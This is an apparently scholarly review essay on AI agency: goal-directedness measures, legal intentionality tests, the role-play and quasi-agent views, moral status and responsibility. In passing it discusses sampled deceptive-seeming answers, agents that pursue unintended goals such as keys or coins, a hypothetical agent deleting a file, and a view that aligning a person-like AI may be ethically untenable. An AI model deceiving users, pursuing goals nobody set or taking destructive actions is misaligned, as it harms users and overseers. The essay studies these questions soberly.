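Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the same 80% chance, and its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

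A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that its score could be given a minus sign instead. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so the same score can mean different things in different tasks.

The researchers tested the measure in a simple grid world with a cliff, where wind sometimes blows the agent off course. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still moved optimally. More policies succeed when the target is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal described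 that behaviour better than the one they had specified.

A system's score depends heavily on which outcomes the measure considers. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

The measure also covers only the conditions the system normally meets. The CoinRun agent would presumably have scored well for pursuing coins during its training. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

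### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing a model's result with the best result its own abilities would permit:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

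For example, suppose a model has to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's towers would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses what ability it has.

The blocks in the experiment were between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement was off by about 10%, but the models could measure any number of times and were told that repeating a measurement would help. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a further task, the models had to build such towers while a fifth of the moves went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on the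 parts of a task separately.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the text did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower from those readings.

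Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Neither was perfect on the building task, but both built about as well as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4o was almost faultless when it only had to build, but no better than the others when it also had to plan. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable in each model. In one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter.

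These models are now well out of date, but the distinction between being unable to do something and not doing it still applies. The score is a better measure of how much a model will do for a goal than of whether it has one, so a low score doesn't show that the model had no goal. A person who measures a shelf once and cuts it too short was still trying to put up a shelf. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times.

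### A grid world studied from inside and outside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. Almost all of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, but only 66.6% were optimal on the most maze-like ones.

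When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text.

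They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They could then judge each move against the reconstructed map as well as the real one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors therefore look like attempts to reach the right goal using an inaccurate map.

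That figure needs some caution because an imprecise reconstruction of the grid will make some wrong moves look right by chance. It would help to know how often this happens with random moves. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, presumably because the model had better information than the probes could recover.

Another set of probes predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time just after the model had finished its written reasoning and 41.5% of the time before it began, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probes predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

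However, the researchers had little success in changing the model's behaviour through these states. Its moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the move. So there is little evidence that this information guides the model the way plans guided the Sokoban network.

### A test drawn from the law

Courts have always had to infer intention from conduct. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, draw on American case law and on philosophers such as Bratman for a Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

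| Quality | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping to a goal despite distractions |
| Foresight | Anticipating delayed and alternative consequences |
| Volition | Starting plans and using tools without a prompt for each step |
| Temporal commitment | Resuming a long plan after an interruption |
| Coherence | Choosing steps that fit the goal and the stated reasons |

The overall score is the average. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses on its own initiative and suggests negotiating positions. They score it at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve important clauses. They have not yet scored a real system, and describe the test as a proposal.

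They aim to help people decide how closely to supervise a machine. The law cannot hold a machine responsible, and if nobody foresaw what it would do, it may be hard to hold any person responsible either. They think developers control how intentional a system is, for instance by shortening its memory to reduce its commitment or by limiting how far it plans ahead.

The average score is a flawed test of intentional action. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, would average 3.2 and reach level 3. But without foresight it can't choose an action for its expected outcome, so on most accounts in this field it would not act intentionally at all. Volition is also a doubtful requirement. A clerk who does only what the manager asks would score poorly on it but still files the letters intentionally.

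The test also rates a system as a whole, while a court wants to know whether a defendant intended a particular result. If the contract program inserted a clause that ruined the other party, its score of 3.0 would not show whether it did so for that purpose. It would be more useful to ask, following Ward and colleagues, whether the program would still have inserted the clause if the other party had been going bankrupt anyway.

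Other lists of qualities are possible. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts existing tests of AI agents under five headings, which include learning and interaction with the environment but not foresight. A system could easily do well on one list and badly on the other.

### Whether the verdict depends on the frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices that the system does not settle. They argue that one must make such a choice for each of the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for minimal agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that come from the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to the goal.

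Testing for intention from behaviour depends on several choices, and Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. When a person walks with a stick, the stick may or may not count as part of the system, depending on what one wants to explain. Another is which causes to include in the causal diagram, since this determines whether an action comes from the system. A third is which goals count, because any behaviour fits some goal, and even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of staying there. The test also depends on what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that links each situation to a response is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

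The choice of system boundary has the clearest effect on the result. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. By their definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. The same thing happens with Ward and colleagues' test if, for example, a robot waters plants in a greenhouse and its owner then installs sprinklers that guarantee growth.

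| What counts as the system | What it does after the sprinklers go in | Verdict on growth |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, with its program fixed | Keeps watering | Not intended |
| The robot and a nightly training process that rewards growth and penalises wasted effort | Stops after a few nights | Intended |
| The robot and its owner | Stops when the owner switches it off | Intended |

Nothing in the greenhouse differs between the rows.

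One reply is that a question about intention usually implies a boundary. Someone who asks whether the robot meant to make the plants grow is asking about the first row, and the answer is no. Someone who asks what the watering was for may well be asking about the third. The two answers don't conflict, just as a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. Once the boundary is fixed, the result doesn't depend on the observer, because describing the first robot differently won't make it stop watering.

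Some frames are also better than others. If a rolling rock had the goal of reaching the valley, we would expect it to go round a wall, but it doesn't. Abel and colleagues allow that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett suggested, but they think it unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results depend on the choice of variables. The choice is hardest to avoid when deciding how much change counts as adapting. Ward and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, which rarely gives the same answer twice, and counted only changes of meaning as adapting.

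### Whether goal-directedness is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that we can only measure how well a formal model fits a system. Part of its argument uses cases that are difficult for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering. If the cheese is a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good.

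In these cases the measure is zero because the mouse cannot affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily the lack of one. To test whether the mouse has the goal of finding cheese, the experimenter needs a maze in which looking for cheese can change the outcome.

A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. Each description fits the same run through the maze, and one could keep adding details forever. But experiments can rule out many of these descriptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this by offering their agents targets in new colours.

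Experiments won't be able to distinguish between some descriptions of an agent's goal, but this is also true of people. Someone who goes out for cheese may have no preference about the brand. Their goal is then no more specific than getting cheese, but it doesn't follow that whether they want cheese depends on how an observer interprets them.

The third difficulty the paper raises is that agents influence each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits what researchers can compute, but according to the paper, a failure to measure intention is not evidence that it is absent.

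Looking inside the system does no better, according to the paper. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, so a network's internals don't reveal its goal. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one failed probe of raw weights, especially since Mini and colleagues redirected their maze agent by editing its activity.

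The paper proposes running agents in realistic simulations and observing whether they persist, respect norms and affect their surroundings, without assigning them goals. It concedes that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations did not cover. Yet one of the main reasons to identify an agent's goal is to predict what it will do in new situations. If CoinRun were simulated only with the coin at the end of the level, observers would see a persistent and successful agent, but they would not learn that it would run past the coin if the coin were placed elsewhere.

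## Whether the whole system is the agent

Whether the greenhouse robot watered the plants on purpose depended on what counted as part of the robot. Suppose we settle that boundary and describe every state inside it, including the stored goal, the information about the plants and the commands to the pump. Some philosophers think even a complete description of these states can leave out the agent who acts.

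### The disappearing agent

David Velleman gave this objection its best-known form in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). On the standard theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. Velleman complained that the agent causes the movement in a typical intentional action, but on this theory only states within the agent do (Speaks 2004, *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*).

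In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of grievances had already hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, which sharpened his replies. His behaviour carried out the resolution, and this was no fluke, unlike the climber's loosening his hold from fright. Yet the man may feel that the resolution produced his behaviour without his taking part.

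Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, reply that agents themselves cause actions, and that this causation can't be reduced to events inside them. Velleman rejected this and looked for a mental state that could play the agent's role. He proposed a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which strengthens whichever motive the best reasons support. This desire never strengthened the man's resolution. An engineer could build a component to play the same role. The modulator in the simulated robot that resisted food was a crude version, though it did not weigh reasons.

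Velleman's solution is still reductive, since it treats the agent's contribution as nothing more than that of the right states. Wallace remarks in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental* that such a reduction is incredible to common sense. One may fairly ask why one more desire should count as the man himself when the resolution did not. Jennifer Hornsby goes further in *Agency and Alienation*, arguing that we should give up the standard story and stop searching for an agent among the workings of the mind. An agent is someone with a place in the world, and we miss her if we look only at her parts.

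The objection can seem stronger against machines, because engineers can list all the parts and none of them acts. But List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's observation that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If having mindless parts ruled out being an agent, no person would have acted either. The machine's disadvantage is instead that it may be unclear which whole is supposed to be acting. Velleman's man is an obvious candidate for the agent even if he took no part in the quarrel, whereas with a language model there are several candidates.

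### The network, the character and the running system

The first candidate is the trained network. One copy of its weights can serve many conversations, helping one user sell a car while helping another talk the price down. If the network were the agent, it would be pursuing both goals at once. It also does nothing until someone runs it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say what "the system" is, since the network is a set of operations that transform any input, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to continue what he was doing.

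Another candidate is the character that appears in the conversation. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They illustrated this with twenty questions, in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all the answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. It seems the chatbot never settled on an object and only played the part of someone who had.

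Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend this view because it separates what a system can perform from what it is. They prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but gets those goals from people. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, but that users can learn from them by pretending that they do. Barandiaran and Almendros think something similar happens when we imagine talking with an absent friend, except that a chatbot's replies come from outside us.

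The role-play view works better for talk than for action. An actor who plays a poisoner harms nobody because there is no poison in the glass. But if a language model agent plays a careless assistant and calls a tool that deletes a file, the file is really deleted. Role-playing is also something people do on purpose, so if the network really is pretending, it has at least one intention. If it isn't, "role-play" is only a comparison, and we still need to know what controls the tool calls. The twenty questions result may not generalise to models that reason before they answer, because such a model can write down an object at the start and stick to it as long as that text remains available.

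David Chalmers proposes a third candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*: a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. It is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, distinct from both the model and the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out what meeting such an entity is like. The objection matters more for explaining why people feel they are talking to someone than for deciding who deleted the file.

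The most plausible candidate for the agent is the model running with its instructions, memory and tools. The model supplies dispositions to respond, the instructions and memory supply the task and earlier decisions, and the tools determine what the system can do. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, a different model took over a session and usually kept to its predecessor's decision if the record was full enough. On Chalmers's account, the same quasi-agent could have continued through the change of model. List also attributes agency to the whole system, and points out that we likewise say a person makes a choice and treat the brain as part of what makes this possible.

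On this view, Woolford and Suzuki created many agents with a single past when they restarted one session many times from the same point. This doesn't affect whether one of them deleted a file on purpose, but it might matter if someone wanted to hold an agent to a promise made before the split. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) say that chatbots lack a unified self and that nobody has yet worked out how to understand the unity of an AI agent.

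### Goals on loan

Even if the whole system is the agent, its goals may belong to someone else. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and a developer tells a coding agent what to repair. According to Chai and Railton, people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, which work out only the subgoals and plans. Sven Nyholm has argued that such machines act as part of collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, rather than on their own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) similarly argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore, whereas it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table.

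A human taxi driver also gets the destination from a passenger, and still drives there intentionally. The objector can answer that the driver adopted the passenger's goal to serve other goals, such as earning a living, and could refuse the fare. That shows the driver has further goals, but not that the drive is any less intentional. People didn't choose all their starting goals either, since nobody decides to get hungry or to dislike pain.

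Training can also give a system goals it didn't borrow from anyone. Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent, for example, came to pursue useless keys, which neither its designers nor any user wanted. The only plausible owner of that goal is the agent. So the objection from borrowed goals is false of some machines, and where it is true, it doesn't rule out intentional action.

List replies to the related complaint that these systems act only when prompted by arguing that a machine may have phases of agency with long pauses between them, just as an animal that hibernates is still an agent when it is awake. A drone that patrols a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody listed in advance would need very little prompting.

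### Nothing at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros make the deeper objection that nothing can go well or badly for a language model. They compare it with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium's metabolism constantly rebuilds both the membrane that separates it from its surroundings and the chemical network inside. Some substances are good for the bacterium because they keep this process going, and others are poisonous because they break it down. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it is changing its relation to its surroundings according to a standard that comes from its own existence.

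Barandiaran and colleagues set out three conditions for minimal agency in 2009. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails two of them and only partly meets the third. It isn't an individual in the required sense, because people and their equipment maintain it and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. It has no norms of its own, because the error measure used to train it came from outside. It is mostly not the source of its interactions, because it responds to prompts, but memory and tools make it more of a source by letting it rewrite the text it will respond to next.

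In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) applies the same conditions but reaches the opposite conclusion. Longin argues that an AI system can tell itself apart from its environment because its programming requires this, that it uses energy to change things, and that it "trivially" has a norm because it minimises error or maximises reward. This argument is inadequate because Barandiaran and colleagues required norms that the system itself generates, and even a thermostat would meet Longin's version of the condition.

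A better reply starts from human goals that have little to do with survival. Someone on hunger strike acts intentionally while weakening their own body. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by holding that animals with nervous systems develop a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a network of habits sustains itself through use. One of them wants to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of an identity formed by such habits, and that identity is the source of the norms that guide the writing.

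But if habits can do this, metabolism isn't strictly necessary, and a machine whose activity continually reshaped and preserved its own habits might qualify. Present language models mostly fall short, since their weights stay fixed while they work. An agent that keeps and revises its own notes comes a little closer. Some coding agents now run tests and correct their work, so Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a model never realises its mistakes unless prompted is no longer true of them. A person usually still sets the original task, though.

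The objection is also limited to what makes a goal matter to a system. A system can have goal-directed control without being at risk. Anyone who thinks that intentional action also requires something to matter to the agent will side with Barandiaran and Almendros, but Davidson's account of a reason doesn't include this requirement.

### Sampling and choosing

The newest of these arguments concerns the random draw that determines each token of a language model's output. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that the draw makes the output less predictable but does not give it an author, because nothing in the process amounts to endorsement, commitment or a first-person perspective on the result. On this view, even models that reason before answering are still performing "statistical selection".

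*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that random sampling can produce an answer other than the one the model rates most probable. Researchers showed a model an equipment log containing seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. The model gave the true answer, "Yes", a much higher probability, but sampling could still produce "No", and a person who read only that output might conclude that the model had lied. Some sampling rules instead removed the less likely answer before sampling, so the false answer could never appear even though the model had given it some probability.

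A "No" produced in this way resembles a slip of the tongue, and the objection is right about that case, but it doesn't follow that the model never chooses. Developers can turn off the randomness so that the model always outputs the most probable token. If chance were the only obstacle to choosing, this would turn the same network into a chooser, which suggests that the random draw doesn't determine whether the model chooses. The action is also usually a tool call, which takes many tokens. If every draw leads to a call that deletes the same file, the randomness affects at most the wording of the call.

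In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the content of an agent's reasoning influenced the probabilities of its actions. When researchers replaced the reasoning partway through with reasoning for a different action, the agent gave the new action a probability of 60% to 67%, depending on where they made the cut, and the original action 13% to 17%. In a second experiment, adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, while adding a sentence in support of the current favourite raised its average probability from 76% to 99%. A random draw among actions would not respond to reasoning in this way. However, the results don't show that the agent weighs reasons well, since a bare statement of support had such a large effect.

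The objection about the first-person perspective is separate, because it would still apply with sampling switched off. Lindsey's models disowned words that a user had planted, so they distinguished their own outputs in at least a narrow sense. Whether that is enough depends on how much self-knowledge intentional action requires.

### When an explanation needs an agent

In an account of free will, List gives a general reply to objections that describe a system's machinery and conclude that nobody is acting. On this account, free will requires three things. The system must be an intentional agent, with something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its intentional states must make the difference to what it does, so that it wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with the intention in similar circumstances.

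List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour. We believe in gravity because our best explanations require it, and we should believe in a machine's agency on the same grounds. Dennett sometimes makes this explanatory usefulness part of the definition of an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

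We explain actions by what a system wants and believes, which is a less detailed description than its full state. A program's goals and beliefs may therefore leave several actions open even if its full state allows only one next move. For example, we explain a yes vote by the voter's intention to support the proposal, since many different brain states would have raised the same arm. In both deterministic and partly random systems, what matters is whether the action varies with the system's goals and beliefs.

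Thermostats don't qualify, because we can explain them perfectly well without attributing choices to them. List says the same of a simple chess computer, which we can describe as a function from positions to moves. That claim is less secure, because the only practical way to specify the function may be to say that it picks the best move by the computer's own measure. List concedes in a footnote that this may mean attributing choices to the computer after all.

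List also suggests that an AI system could count as an agent if it were so complex that no other explanation was feasible. Complexity alone can't be enough, because the weather is too complex to predict for long and nobody explains storms by their goals. The intentional explanation also has to succeed. Moreover, this criterion risks making agency depend on our ignorance. Researchers now know a good deal about how a Sokoban network builds its plans, and it would be strange if each discovery made the network less of an agent. List's better answer is that the intentional and mechanistic levels of explanation don't compete. We can know how the network extends a path and still explain its moves by its goal of getting a box to a target. The mechanism explains how that intentional explanation could be true.

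### Thresholds and profiles

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend asking whether a system is an agent, as this report has done so far. They think agents differ in kind from things with a few agent-like qualities, because we treat them differently. For example, we trust agents but rely on machines, and people who live with a cat learn to keep mugs away from the edge of a table. To count as an agent, on their view, a system must have actions and goals that always depend on its surroundings, its abilities, and what it has itself learned and achieved, and that change these in turn. In 2024 they judged that language models did not meet this threshold, but that adding memory and laboratory tools might be a way to reach it.

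Other researchers prefer to profile a system across several capacities. Dung scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting its own activity and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their list breaks down the steps from registering a situation to acting on it and learning from the result, but it has no separate entry for acting for reasons, so Dung's is more useful here.

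The table applies Dung's dimensions to three systems. Chai and Railton describe the vacuum cleaner, which learns a map of a room, checks the dust now and then, and turns itself on and off. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The language model agent is a current one with software tools.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | AlphaZero | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
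| Goal-directedness | Minimal: keeps dust down despite new dirt | High: compares the expected results of moves | Fairly high: changes course when its task changes, with lapses |
| Autonomy | Starts itself, but learns only the layout | Learned its play without human games, but waits for a game to start | Usually waits for a task, then works unaided |
| Efficacy | High within one room | Low: affects only a game | High wherever its tools reach, none without them |
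| Planning | Little that it has learned | High within the game | Long plans, which it may drop or lose track of |
| Intentionality | None | Little: cannot reflect on its reasons | Some: can state and revise reasons, though these don't always control what it does |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The vacuum cleaner scores higher than AlphaZero on efficacy but lower on planning, so neither has more agency overall. The one threshold Dung keeps is that an agent must have a goal. A robot that moved entirely at random wouldn't meet it, even if it started moving on its own and had large effects on the world.

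In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) also considers how widely an ability applies, which these scores can hide. A game-playing system may pursue its goal coherently but be unable to function outside the game. A language model works in almost any setting, but an irrelevant detail in the prompt may change its behaviour. Ward thinks we have more reason to attribute agency to a system that adapts robustly across many environments in pursuit of coherent goals.

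Profiles are better than thresholds for comparing systems, but to tell whether a particular act was intentional, one has to look at what controlled it. AlphaZero's low efficacy has no bearing on whether it sacrificed a bishop on purpose, and the language model agent's high efficacy doesn't show that it meant to delete the file.

### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers who write about moral status think it depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some now suggest that agency could be enough without sentience. Dung doesn't endorse this but uses the five dimensions to ask which kind of agency might be enough.

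Minimal goal-directedness seems necessary, since a being that sought and avoided nothing would have no interests for us to respect. It can't be sufficient, because hiding dust from a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't wrong it. Planning brings longer-term interests, and death is bad for people partly because it ends their projects. But stopping a coding agent halfway through a repair also frustrates a plan, and this doesn't seem to harm anyone except the user. Dung considers reflective endorsement more promising. A being that examines its goals and decides to keep them takes an attitude of care towards them, so its goals might matter to it in a morally relevant way.

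A defender of sentience will ask why failing at something is bad for a being that can't mind failing. One answer is that we can wrong people without their feeling anything, for example by breaking a promise to someone who never finds out. The defender can reply that the victim is still sentient. Such cases don't settle the matter, because all the uncontroversial ones involve sentient beings.

The question is open partly because agency and consciousness seem separable. List notes that we can imagine a being that makes and controls its choices without experiencing anything, and another that has experiences but controls nothing. Agency and consciousness may still go together in practice, and Dung leaves open whether the highest forms of agency require experience.

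Ward asks when an AI system would be a person, which requires more than agency. The system would also need theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others believe and want, and self-awareness, including the ability to evaluate its own goals and change them as a result. In early 2025 Ward found the evidence on language models inconclusive and knew of no test for that last ability. Ward thinks that if a system did meet all three requirements, trying to control it and align it with our values might be ethically untenable.

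### Responsibility

Intention is not enough for moral responsibility. A cat may knock over a glass on purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. List holds that responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will. Great apes, for instance, probably make and control choices but largely lack the capacity to think about them morally. Bello and Bridewell similarly reserved their highest grade of control for agents that can reason about explicit norms. The acquittal of Kenneth Parks shows that legal responsibility also depends on awareness and control, not just on behaviour that seems to pursue a goal.

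Freire and colleagues distinguish between a language model giving good moral answers and acting for moral reasons. They report three difficulties in testing even whether its answers are good. The model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training text, many considerations interact in a moral judgement, and the same model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The last difficulty is a serious problem for holding a model responsible, because blaming someone presupposes that they hold the view they acted on.

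In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that better moral reasoning wouldn't help a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose its reward function gives 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because learning adjusts the values of actions by the standard the reward function sets. Similarly, if the reward function gives points for cruelty and none for kindness, the agent can't knowingly and competently do the right thing. Sripada concludes that it isn't truly responsible for doing wrong.

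Sripada considers several possible solutions. Randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A second reward function could choose among first-level ones, but someone would have to fix that in advance too. The designer could set the goal "do whatever morality requires" and let the agent work out the rest. But another agent might start with "do whatever your selfish interests require", and the same moral reasoning would then have no influence on it.

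One weakness is that a trained agent's goals need not match its reward, as CoinRun showed, so an agent rewarded for cheese may knowingly run past it. Sripada could reply that training still fixed whatever goal the agent ended up with. A stronger response is to question whether responsibility requires being able to act against one's deepest values. Martin Luther allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. List argues that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. If that is a free choice, an agent that always picks cruelty because it values cruelty may be choosing freely too.

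Sripada accepts that the argument would apply to people if human minds work by reinforcement learning, and regards that as an open empirical question. If they do work that way, anyone who uses the argument to excuse machines must also excuse every human wrongdoer who knew what they were doing.
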